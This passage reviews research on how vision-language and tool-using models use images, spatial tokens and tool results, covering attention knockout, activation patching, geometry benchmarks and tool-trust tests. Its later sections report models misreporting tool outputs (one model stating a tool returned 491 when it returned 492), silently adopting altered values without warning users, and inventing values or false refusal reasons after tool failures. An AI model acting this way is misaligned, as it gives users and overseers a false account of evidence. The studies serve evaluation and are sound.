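The likely reason is that the text tokens also hold a copy of the image information. To test this, Salazar and colleagues gave the model a picture of random noise and replaced the text tokens' states with those from a run with the real picture. The model then named the drawn objects correctly every time, and its accuracy was at least 81.9% on every task. The text tokens' states were enough by themselves, even in tasks where the model had followed the image tokens when the two conflicted.

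Knockout thus measures whether the model can manage without a route, not whether it normally uses it. If either of two routes is sufficient, blocking one leaves accuracy unchanged, and a tester who blocks each separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. This would explain at least some of the conflicting conclusions from earlier knockout experiments about how visual information travels. Blocking both routes in the same run solves this problem, though some information may still get through. Salazar and colleagues left the prompt's special formatting tokens unblocked, and suggest that these may explain why the losses in the last column are so small.

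A language model can also compensate for weaknesses in the image encoder's output. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the image representations of three models by limiting how much information could pass between different parts of the picture. The language model largely made up for the loss.

A drop in accuracy needs checking too, because an intervention can push the model into states it never normally enters. Zhang identified 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B (each head is one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) through which tokens of the second picture attend to the first. Blocking that attention lowered accuracy on the squiggles by 17.4 points. But about half of the runs ended up with internal vectors of abnormal size, and in the remaining runs accuracy fell by only 3.1 points.

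Zhang therefore kept the total attention to the first picture the same but spread it evenly over that picture. Nearly all runs then stayed in the normal range, and accuracy fell by 17.2 points to 24.0%, which is no better than guessing. The same changes to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The answer therefore depends on the comparison these heads make, but apparently not on the result that the probe found at the answer position.

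### What the encoder sees and the answer leaves out

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with direct readouts of their image encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The readouts did well, but the models often scored close to chance, and their answers resembled the ones they gave without a picture.

Fu and colleagues considered three explanations in *Hidden in plain sight*. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder, which suggests that the visual information doesn't degrade on its way through. Adding trained vectors in front of the prompt helped only a little, so the prompt probably wasn't the main problem. The remaining explanation was that the language model uses the information poorly. When they trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, training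 the language model helped most. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, because the language model is usually by far the largest part and so has the most capacity to learn a new task.

Later work mostly supports the main finding but complicates the explanation. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* reports that the information needed to separate objects from their background builds up over the first two thirds of the layers and then drops steeply, so the information may last longer for some tasks than for others. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) raised accuracy in four model families without further training by using attention in the deeper layers to highlight the relevant part of the picture. Their method is useful because it changes the model's answers, which a probe can't do.

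Zhang's experiments suggest that information gets lost in more than one place. With the squiggles, the comparison reached the answer position, but the model didn't use it. A harder task is to find the same part on two different objects, such as the left ear of two different cats. The states at the relevant image tokens matched these parts 16.3 points better than a probe at the answer position did, so much of the information never reached that position in Qwen3-VL-8B. On a third task, finding the same point in two views of one surface, the model was right 77.0% of the time and the probe barely did better. Models therefore no longer perform near chance on every task of this kind.

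Training can recover much of the loss. Zhang adjusted only the 32 comparison heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, using 2,000 examples of the matching-parts task. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 71.2%. But adjusting the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so the choice of heads accounts for only a small part of the gain. A small adjustment spread over all layers raised accuracy to 79.2%.

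Another disputed explanation is that models need a name for what they see. *VLMs Need Words* reports that models match nameable shapes much better than unnameable ones, and that teaching them invented names narrows the difference. Zhang also found that models answered more accurately on nameable shapes, but the probe was more accurate on them too. The gap between probe and answer accuracy differed by less than three points between the two kinds of shape. Names seem to help models compare shapes without helping them report the result.

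A tester can locate such losses in a new model by placing probes at several points. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) probed the encoder, the connector's output and the language model's output, and compared all three results with the model's responses.

### Tokens trained to carry depth or space

Some models can reason partly without words. Before answering, they produce a series of tokens, either vectors or special symbols, that represent something visual, such as how far each part of a scene is from the camera. Models trained to do this often score higher, but the scores alone don't show that a model uses what the tokens contain. The improvement could also come from the extra computation the tokens allow, or from learning to predict depth, which may help the model even if it later ignores its predictions.

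Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026), in *Ablate-to-Validate*, tested this by replacing the tokens and leaving everything else alone. They trained two models to produce depth tokens and asked which of three to five marked points was closest to the camera, using 372 questions. One version used continuous vectors and the other discrete symbols from a fixed set. These are the accuracies:

| Tokens the model received | LLaVA-13B, vectors | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, vectors | LLaVA-13B, symbols | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, symbols |
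|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 74.46% | 68.55% | 77.69% | 71.24% |
| True depth | 74.73% | 67.74% | 78.76% | 80.64% |
| Random | 72.58% | 67.20% | 68.82% | 51.34% |
| None (trained without them) | 76.68% | 58.87% | 76.68% | 58.87% |

Qwen's score depended on the symbols, falling by almost 20 points with random ones and rising by more than 9 with correct ones. The content of the vectors hardly mattered. Qwen scored 9.7 points higher with vectors than without, but 86% of that gain remained when the vectors were random, and the rest amounts to five questions. The version of LLaVA with vectors did worse than the one without.

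The result of this test can depend heavily on what replaces the vectors. CoVT, another model that produces visual vectors, scored 76.26% on one set of questions. Its score fell to 21.39% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the vectors with pure noise, but only to 74.65% when they used random vectors drawn from the same distribution as the real ones. The pure noise had disrupted the model, so a tester who tried only that replacement would have wrongly concluded that the vectors' content had a large effect. Replacing the vectors with zeros can be just as misleading.

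Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Spatial Thoughts*, object that replacing a token's input vector may not remove the information that matters. They trained a model to produce "space tokens", whose internal states encode the three-dimensional layout of a scene and the boxes that surround its objects. Replacing these tokens' input vectors barely changed the average score on questions about indoor videos, which was 68.6% to 68.8%, compared with 68.9% normally. But the input vector only enters the first layer, and in every later layer the token can gather information from the video through attention, so useful content may build up after the replacement.

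One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this objection. For CoVT and a similar model, Mull-Tokens, replacing every vector with a copy of the first gave exactly the same scores as leaving them alone, as would happen if the input vectors had been identical to begin with.

Schofield and colleagues therefore left the space tokens in place and stopped the model from attending to them while it wrote the answer. The average score fell from 63.4% to 55.3%. The score for estimating object size fell from 79.0% to 63.7%, while scores on questions about planning a route or the order in which objects appeared changed little.

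This is good evidence that the model uses the states at those positions, but Schofield and colleagues also conclude that it needs the spatial information in them. The experiment lacks a control that blocks the same number of ordinary tokens. The starting score was also 5.5 points below the model's usual 68.9%, because the test required different attention software. They argue, plausibly, that this affected both conditions equally, but the drop shows that the score can change by several points for reasons unrelated to spatial information.

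Activation patching could determine what the space tokens contribute. An experimenter would take two videos of the same room that differ only in the size of a table, and copy the space tokens' computed states at every layer from the model's run on the second video into its run on the first. If the model's estimate of the table's size then matches the second video, the space tokens carry size information and the model uses it. If it doesn't, the answer tokens may have got the original size directly from the image tokens, so the experimenter should repeat the test with the answer tokens blocked from attending to the image tokens.

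## Testing geometry, where words can stand in for space

A model can often turn a spatial problem into numbers or a caption and solve the rest as text, so a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model used the shape.

*The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) gives a simple example. A triangle starts at −0.6 on a horizontal line, and a cup stands at 0.2. The model has to shift the triangle 0.8 to the right and say whether it is then in the cup. Since −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, the two now share a position, and a model that can add will probably say yes even if it has no representation of what a triangle or a cup looks like.

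The sum gives only the triangle's centre, but whether the triangle fits also depends on its width and the cup's opening. A tester could keep the same positions, draw half of the triangles too wide for the cup, and leave all sizes out of the text. The sum would be the same every time, and a model that relied on it would get half of the questions right.

This deals with the numbers in the prompt but not with those the model writes itself. The model may look at the picture, write that the triangle is about 0.3 wide and the opening about 0.2, and compare the two widths. The answer then depends on the picture only through the written measurements. No choice of question can rule this out, so the tester also has to intervene on the picture or the text.

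### Moving the problem from the text into the figure

Some diagram tests remove information from the text in stages, so the model must find it in the figure. In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sorted the text of 2,612 school mathematics problems into descriptions of what the figure plainly shows, properties that take more effort to see (such as parallel lines), and measurements needed to solve the problem. Annotators then made six versions of each problem. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4V, the best model in the comparison, and of college students on a subset of 788 problems.

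| In the text, besides the question | In the figure | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, properties, measurements | Diagram | 54.7% | 71.2% |
| Properties, measurements | Diagram | 41.4% | 70.9% |
| Descriptions, properties, measurements | No figure | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Measurements | Diagram | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| Properties | Diagram with measurements | 34.4% | 68.3% |
| Nothing (the question is in the figure too) | Diagram with properties and measurements | 31.6% | 66.7% |

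The students lost 0.3 points without the descriptions and 29.5 points without the diagram. GPT-4V lost 13.3 points without the descriptions and 6.0 without the diagram, so it depended more on the descriptions than on the diagram.

MathVerse is also known for the finding that some models did better without a diagram. That finding comes from a score in which GPT-4 graded the intermediate steps. On final answers, the two models cited as examples did worse without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max fell from 30.7% to 28.9%, and InternLM-XComposer2 fell from 22.3% to 16.5%.

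Newer models still do better when the diagram is described in words. *ChitraMiti* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 geometry problems in Bengali, giving them the diagram, a written description of it, or both. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, scored 28.7% with the diagram alone and 34.0% with the description, whether or not the diagram was included. On 500 problems from school textbooks, it scored 35.0% with the diagram alone, 42.8% with the description alone and 45.2% with both.

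Reza and colleagues conclude that the description alone is statistically equivalent to the description plus the diagram. But they count scores less than five points apart as equivalent, and on the first set the description added only 5.3 points to Gemma's score. A diagram could help nearly as much as the description and still be counted as making no difference. The scores are also low partly because responses were limited to 64 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to work out a geometry problem.

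They also changed one spatial relation in the description while the correct diagram stayed in view. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 12.0 points, so at least some models followed the text over the diagram. The smaller drops may be due to chance, because this test used only 200 problems and the scores before the change appear to come from the full 1,000.

### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

As in the disc test, if accuracy drops when information moves from the text to the figure, the model may have misread the figure or failed to reason with the information in it.

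*When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026) separates these explanations by giving one model the same 240 diagrams in three forms: the image, a text version that a vision-language model extracted without seeing the question, and the exact structure from the diagram's source file. Accuracy was 87% with the exact structure and below 30% with either the image or the extracted text. The model could therefore reason about the structure but mostly struggled to extract it from the image.

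In a related experiment, changing a single connection relevant to the question meant the model almost never gave its original answer, while changing an irrelevant connection usually left the answer the same. This shows that the answers depended on the structure the model received.

However, the 87% measures reasoning about a list of connections. A diagram of boxes and arrows loses little when written out as a list, because its exact distances and angles rarely matter. An irregular outline is harder to put into words, so a model could do very well on this test and still be unable to judge whether one odd shape fits into another.

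### Does reasoning in words help or hurt?

If a model handles space badly in words, writing out its reasoning might make its spatial answers worse. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 sets of spatial questions, with and without an instruction to reason first. Reasoning first lowered accuracy by an average of 3% across a range of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. Its largest loss was on questions about depth and distance (83.8% to 76.1%), and it improved slightly on two of the 13 sets.

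They also tested eight models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason. Seven scored lower than the original model did when it answered directly, though two of them were less than 0.2 points behind, which is effectively a tie. The eighth scored only 0.6 points higher. These results show almost no general gain in spatial accuracy from the training. For five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, reasoning before answering raised or lowered the average score by at most 1.2 points.

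A second test replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4% of the time when answering directly, but only 43.4% when it reasoned first. GThinker, a reasoning model, chose it 5.6% of the time. Another reasoning model, ViGoRL, described a cave entrance below some trees in one of the grey pictures and gave pixel coordinates for both, so coordinates in written reasoning don't prove that a model located anything.

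*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 models on 12 kinds of task. Reasoning step by step lowered performance by 4.6% at drawing a box round a named object and by 4.8% at counting objects, but raised it by 6.1% on mathematics and 2.9% on science questions. This reasoning seems to hurt on tasks that mostly involve reading the picture and to help when most of the work comes afterwards. The samples were small, with 200 to 300 questions for each of these tasks.

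The title refers to a pattern in longer reasoning. Jin and colleagues split each response into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered the picture and where it reconsidered its own argument. The model reconsidered the picture less and less as the response went on, while it reconsidered its argument most often around the middle. But Jin and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to count plain descriptions, such as a red circle next to a box, as reconsidering the picture. Most solutions start by describing the picture, so the decline would appear even if the model had no reason to look again.

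### When the answer follows the sentence

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, investigated why writing can lower spatial accuracy. Many of the questions show two overlapping shapes and ask which is in front. Each picture has a twin in which the shapes have swapped places, so the correct answer is the opposite. The main test has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning about the first picture.
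2. Zhang removes the concluding sentence and keeps the rest.
3. The model answers with this text and the original picture.
4. It answers again with the same text and the twin.

The image effect is the percentage of answers that are right for the first picture, minus the percentage that give that same answer for the twin. It is 100 if the answer always follows the picture and 0 if the picture makes no difference.

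| Pictures and models | Image effect, answering directly | Image effect, own reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes, seven small open models | 3.0 to 76.5 | 2.0 to 8.9 |
| Drawn shapes, Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8 | 0.1 |
| Mirrored photographs, average of the seven | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Objects pasted onto photographs, average of the seven | 20.5 | 3.0 |

Once these models had written which shape was in front, the picture hardly affected their answers. The 0.1 for Qwen3-VL-32B understates the picture's effect, because some conclusions remained in the middle of the text. When Zhang also removed those, the effect rose to 24.2, still far below 92.8.

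Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which the seven models were right when they answered directly but wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last spatial relation in the model's written reasoning was false. In another 24%, that relation was true, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Most errors of the second kind came from questions that reversed the wording. After a planted true statement that F is in front of K, Molmo-7B-D correctly answered 99.0% of questions that repeated the statement, but only 17.1% of those that asked "Is K behind F?" Someone picturing the two shapes would find both questions equally easy, so the model was evidently relying on the statement's wording.

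Showing the image again after the reasoning raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so forgetting the image can't explain the losses. Length isn't the cause either, because neutral text of the same length had little effect as long as it came in a separate turn from the answer.

Writing helps when what the model writes is more accurate than its direct answer would have been. Many of the models often treated the lower shape as closer, and writing weakened this tendency in all 13 models that Zhang checked for it. Two reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points on drawn shapes. On 767 questions about ordinary photographs, reasoning changed the seven small models' accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.3 points and had no clear effect on any of them, so the large losses come mainly from artificial scenes.

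### Models that look again

The best counter-evidence comes from the strongest current models. Zhang gave six closed models harder drawings, with thin overlaps, blur and low contrast, and found no significant loss from visible reasoning in any of them. When the picture was swapped but the models' own earlier text was kept, three of them still followed the new picture. The image effect was 74.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, 90.0 for GPT-6-Astra and 92.0 for Gemini-4-Argon, about the same as when they answered directly. It was between 1.3 and 4.1 for the other three, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4.

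The difference may come from hidden reasoning rather than the models themselves. Zhang ran the last three with hidden reasoning switched off, whereas Claude used it before every answer about a swapped picture, and GPT-6-Astra used it before nearly every such answer on the harder drawings. On 59 pairs of easier pictures, GPT-6-Astra used no hidden reasoning and still followed the picture every time, but the model chose when to skip the reasoning.

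The result is harder to interpret in the 17 cases where Claude's text about the original picture was false. The image effect in these cases was −52.9. Claude tended to keep its false answer for the original but switch to a different wrong answer for the twin, although its earlier text would have been correct for the twin. Zhang takes this to mean that Claude detected the change of picture but did not correct its mistakes. A model that re-examined both pictures and misread them in the same way would produce the same result.

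Some models can also change their visual input while reasoning. In an example from Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on a picture whose key part was covered by a mosaic, found too little detail, and declined to answer. In a second example, a model used a visual tool to find the queens on a chessboard and then solved the puzzle with code. These are single examples, and the second again turns a spatial problem into coordinates. When Jin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to use tools, it tended to choose calculators and other text-based tools.

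A model's reasoning can also contain tokens that aren't words. Schofield and colleagues' method for training their space tokens raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about indoor videos by 4.3 points, but it also included further training on spatial questions, so the tokens may not account for the whole gain.

### Hiding the words when the model answers

In all of these tests, the model can still read earlier text when it answers, but Magnan and Kozlowski built a model that can't. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that takes no images, and added about 4.4% more parameters to handle geometry. Each object is a token made from five numbers for its position, rotation and size, $(x, y, \cos\theta, \sin\theta, s)$, and 32 numbers that encode its outline. An external memory, the object workspace, stores these numbers.

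The triangle problem then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and creates an empty entry for the triangle and another for the cup.
2. It fills in each object's position and shape.
3. It outputs a change of about +0.8 in the triangle's $x$, and the software adds this to the stored value.
4. It writes a marker that places the current objects and the question at the end of the sequence.
5. From the marker onwards, a mask blocks attention to everything before it, and the model answers.

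If the marker is at position $m$, the mask prevents every token at position $i \ge m$ from attending to any token at position $j < m$. These later tokens cannot attend to the −0.6 or the instruction to move, so the model can answer only from the question and the stored objects.

Magnan and Kozlowski then overwrote the stored objects just before the answer, on 300 new problems.

| Objects at answer time | All questions | Naming a shape | Position | Gaps and contact | Containment and other puzzles |
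|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 71% | 100% | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| Exact values | 70% | 100% | 96% | 58% | 61% |
| All zeros | 38% | 0% | 54% | 30% | 41% |
| Random values | 36% | 0% | 57% | 26% | 39% |

In another 200 problems, the prompt gave no numbers, only relations between objects, such as one being to the left of another. The model laid out the scene itself and answered every yes-or-no question correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the objects were zeros or random values. A model could solve such problems by logic alone, but the mask hid the statements it would have needed to do so.

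The mask makes this test easier to interpret because it leaves only one route to the answer. If the earlier text were still visible, accuracy might not drop when the objects are overwritten, either because the model never used them or because it could rely on the words instead. Attention knockout has the same problem when two routes carry the same information. The model also learned to answer with the mask in place, so the mask doesn't put it in an unfamiliar state.

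Overwriting an object with zeros, however, leaves it with no size or direction, so some of the fall could come from disruption. It would be better to replace the scene with another valid one. The experimenter could change only the triangle's stored position, from 0.2 to 0.6, and check whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

The mask also doesn't rule out arithmetic. After the move, the workspace holds an $x$ of about 0.2 for both objects, so the model could guess that one is inside the other by comparing the two numbers. The shape-naming questions are better evidence that the model reads the outlines, since nothing else in the workspace identifies an object. But the model got only 55% right on questions about gaps and contact, where the exact outlines matter most and positions help least.

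We can infer little about ordinary models from this experiment. Magnan and Kozlowski trained their model on exact positions and shapes, in flat scenes with about 50 basic outlines, and taught it to answer without the earlier text. An ordinary vision-language model has no such workspace, can read all of its earlier text, and has not been trained to answer without it. The result shows that a language model can learn to answer from stored geometry when it can't read the earlier text, but not which source a model uses when it has both.

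Ordinary models aren't trained with the same mask, so a drop in accuracy after applying it would be hard to interpret. Zhang's method, which keeps the text and swaps the picture, needs no special training and also works on closed models.

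## Testing whether tool results enter the reasoning

Swapping a picture while the written reasoning stays the same has a close counterpart for tools. Most tool results are short pieces of text, so an experimenter can change one number and leave everything else alone. The basic test has four steps:

1. Ask the question several times without the tool, to find out what the model answers by itself.
2. Let the model call the real tool, and save the result.
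3. Run the question again with the same result, except for the value that bears on the answer.
4. Classify the final answer.

If the question is 17 × 23 and the altered calculator returns 401, an answer of 391 is the model's own and an answer of 401 is the tool's. The model might also combine the two, for example by giving both numbers, or it might refuse to answer or give a third number.

The adoption rate measures how often a wrong result gets through:

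$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{runs whose final answer repeats the altered value}}{\text{runs in which the tool returned the altered value}}.$$

The override rate is the same fraction, taken only over questions the model answers correctly without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, a question qualifies if the model gets it right in at least two of three tries.

A high adoption rate is not a fault in itself, because people give models tools to supply information the models lack. A model that can't know today's exchange rate should repeat the one it looks up. A high override rate is closer to a sign of a fault, but it doesn't prove bad judgement either. Six of the models in that experiment answered 94.2% of factual questions correctly with unaltered search results, and about 53% without searching. An agent that always trusted the search would have an override rate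 of 100%, but it would be right far more often than one that trusted its memory.

A tester should therefore also measure how often the model accepts a correct result over its own wrong answer. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 542 factual questions and found that four small instruction-trained models mostly followed the tool whether it was right or wrong. They kept a correct answer against a wrong tool result in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases, and accepted a correct result over their own wrong answer in 86.0% to 93.1%. When the model and the tool were both wrong, the models still repeated the tool's value in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases.

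### The tool that returned 492

The four classes of answer do not cover cases in which the model misreports what the tool returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes claimed a tool had returned the expected result when it had returned a wrong or surprising one. In one case, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

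A grader who checked only the number would mark this answer correct, and might even praise the model for resisting a faulty tool, even though the user received a false account of the evidence. The fourth step of the test therefore also needs a record of the tool result stated in the answer.

Anthropic's first analysis found active features related to bugs and deception. (A feature is a pattern in the internal states that tends to appear with one recognisable concept.) This raised the possibility that the model had meant to deceive. To investigate, Anthropic computed an attribution graph, which traces how features on earlier tokens contribute to a particular output. It showed two competing influences on the number:

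- A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool result. Attention to that result raised the score of the wrong answer, 492.
- A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the user's message. The model had already computed 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and attention to that earlier computation raised the score of 491.

The second influence was stronger. A model turns scores into probabilities exponentially, so if the score for 491 is $d$ higher than the score for 492, 491 is $e^d$ times as likely, or about seven times as likely when $d = 2$. The tool result can therefore change the scores without changing the text.

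Anthropic also found that features for deception and false information were active on the tokens after the model wrote "491". An activation oracle, a version of the model trained to put internal states into words, described the assistant as "about to complete a deceptive response". When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

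Anthropic concludes that the wrong report came from the earlier computation and not from an intention to deceive, and that the model afterwards recognised the report as misleading. The graph supports the first conclusion, at least for this one episode, and the number can't have been caused by states that arose after it. The second conclusion is less certain. The true result was still in the context, so the later states may represent only that the text contains a false statement, and nothing about the model's own conduct. An activation oracle also writes free text, which can include details that aren't in the states it describes.

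Activation patching could test the graph directly. An experimenter would replace the states of the problem's tokens with those from a similar problem whose answer is 493 and check whether the model then writes that the tool returned 493.

### When the wrong result wins

The 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* often made the opposite mistake. The researchers gave the models web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code, then changed the results in plausible ways. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, they rewrote the search results to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. They multiplied or divided the code results by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

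| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% of the altered results and Muse only 4.9%. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem on its own may still adopt an altered result. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0% on a set of 90 search questions. These rates are imprecise because the set was small, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%.

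The written reasoning often contained the right answer even when the model repeated an altered code result. Qwen3-30B-Think repeated one in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and included the correct value in 73.0%, but none of its final answers included a warning to the user. In 173 such runs of the larger Qwen3-235B-Think, the reasoning included the correct value in 64.2% and the answer included a warning in 12. The correct-value figures are more informative than the conflict figure, which also counted remarks about rounding and formatting. The reasoning available for the two GPT models in this analysis hardly ever included the correct value, but OpenAI provides only summaries, which may leave it out.

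In these runs the model used the tool's value instead of its own, the reverse of what happened with 491 and 492. Nearly all of the final answers again omitted the value that the model didn't use. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 responses that repeated a wrong result, and none of the responses acknowledged the disagreement. In two of four model families, a probe found that the model's own correct answer ranked near the top internally while the model wrote the tool's wrong one.

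### What tips the balance

The attribution graph suggests that in both failures, the tool result and the model's own computation each raise the score of one answer, and the model writes the answer with the higher score. This explanation extrapolates from a single episode in one model. If it holds more widely, the model should write its own answer when it has a firm one before the tool result arrives, and the tool's answer when it doesn't.

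Most of the evidence from the 14 models fits. They adopted 13.0% of altered results for addition, 42.7% for multiplication and 57.1% for logarithms. They adopted 56.3% of altered results with the correct sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed, an error a model can spot without doing the calculation. In web search, they adopted 59.7% of altered values for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. Plausibility also mattered. Adoption fell from 68.0% to 12.6% when the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the German chancellor.

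However, the override rate for logarithms was 57.7%, even though it covers only problems that the models could solve. A likely reason is that a model without a tool has to work through the problem, while a model with a tool can call it first and so has no answer of its own to compare with the result.

A comparison of how the wrong value reached the model supports this. Six models adopted the altered number in 1.8% of cases when the user's message stated it, and in 40.2% when the code tool returned it. The models probably did the calculation themselves when they had no tool to call, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they give more weight to tools than to users. For search questions, where calculation doesn't help, the rates were almost the same (77.4% from the user and 75.4% from the tool).

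Long reasoning can also lead a model to reject a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to solve mathematics problems with code. In one example, the model reasoned that the answer was 18, the code returned the correct answer of 17, and the model still answered 18. Across four models and four problem sets, this kind of mistake made up at least 15% of each model's errors on each set.

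Models rarely ignore results they can't derive. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) asked 19 models for specific values in fields such as finance and medicine, and had the tools return something other than the value a model would probably remember. Seventeen models called the tool and then ignored the result in less than 6% of tasks. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B, at 11.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B, at 30.4%. These are shares of all tasks, so they aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' share of errors.

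### Steps between the result and the answer

In all of these tests, a model can use the tool result just by copying it. In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing integration. They gave five audio-language models a report from a music-analysis tool and varied how many reasoning steps it took to get from the report to the answer. In one task, a piece changes key partway through, and the model has to say whether the new key is major or minor.

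| Steps needed | What the report gives | Accuracy of three open models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The conclusion that the new key is major | 100% |
| 1 | The old key and the new key, such as D major | 57% to 81% |
| 2 | The chord that leads into the new key | 0% to 26% |
| 3 | The notes of that chord | 0% |

Each item was a pair of pieces with opposite answers, and it counted as correct only if the model got both right. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that always answers "major" would score 0%, so the bottom row doesn't mean that the models got every piece wrong.

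The one-step result is the most informative. All three models were right every time when asked directly whether a named key was major or minor, so they had the necessary knowledge but didn't always apply it to the report. Some of their errors may have come from classifying the wrong key, since the report named two keys and the direct question only one. The lower rows are weaker evidence about integration because the models often lacked the necessary music theory. Even the best model could name a chord from its notes only 19% of the time.

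A newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did much better. It reasons internally before it answers, and it scored 86% with two steps and 82% with three. Failure to combine a tool result with musical knowledge is therefore not a general limit of language models.

When Rajesh and colleagues reversed the stated conclusion, all five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, followed it every time, even with the audio available. That was not unreasonable, since the models were poor at detecting the key change from the audio. The results for 60 real guitar recordings are more worrying, because Music Flamingo identified the key from the audio alone in 62% of them but followed a wrong key label every time it also received one. Audio Flamingo 3 identified the key in 50% and followed the wrong label in only 33%.

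Rajesh and colleagues also examined the internal states of one of the open models, Qwen2.5-Omni, by converting them at each layer into scores for the two possible answers. In the two-step version of the key task, the right answer did not gain a clear lead at any layer. In another task, about whether a piece's opening section returns at the end, the right answer was readable at an intermediate layer for 93% of items and then faded. The final answers were wrong in both tasks, although in the second the model had initially extracted the right conclusion from the report.

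If a model reaches a conclusion but fails to use it in its answer, writing the conclusion down might help. Rajesh and colleagues had the model first write what the report indicated, then answer from that statement without seeing the report again. On one task, accuracy rose from 17% to 42%, but on another it fell from 100% to 62% because the statement left out a number the model needed.

A tool result can also replace reasoning that the question requires. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems for which code is useful but can't provide the whole solution. Access to a code tool raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. In their example of what can go wrong, a model searches numerically for the smallest value and reports it without showing that nothing smaller exists.

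Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then compared solutions that reached the correct answer, using GPT-5 as the judge. On average, it preferred the solution written without the tool in 52.4% of comparisons. Models with the tool left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without it. These differences are small, and for two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the solutions written with the tool. The difference generally grew with the number of tool calls, which the researchers take as evidence that heavier tool use weakens reasoning. But harder problems probably also need more calls, which could explain some of the trend.

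### When the tool returns nothing usable

Tools also fail, and the model must then report the failure or make something up. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. No tool call returned a usable value. They classed a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a lack of permission.

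With a typical prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. No responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it reported success with a blank value, and 23.3% were when it returned garbled characters.

Sethi and colleagues' 45.3% includes both invented balances, such as "The current balance is $4,182.30", and responses that repeated the unusable content as if it were the answer, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". The rate of invented balances alone is therefore lower. A tester interested in integration should count the two errors separately, because an invented balance has no basis in the tool result, while a repeated one is copied from it.

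*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently made something up. The figure reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, but after outright denials, agents mostly reported the failure honestly.

When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line saying whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. They argue that the line works because it gives the model an accepted alternative to supplying a value. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so these figures can't show whether the line also makes a model reject good results.

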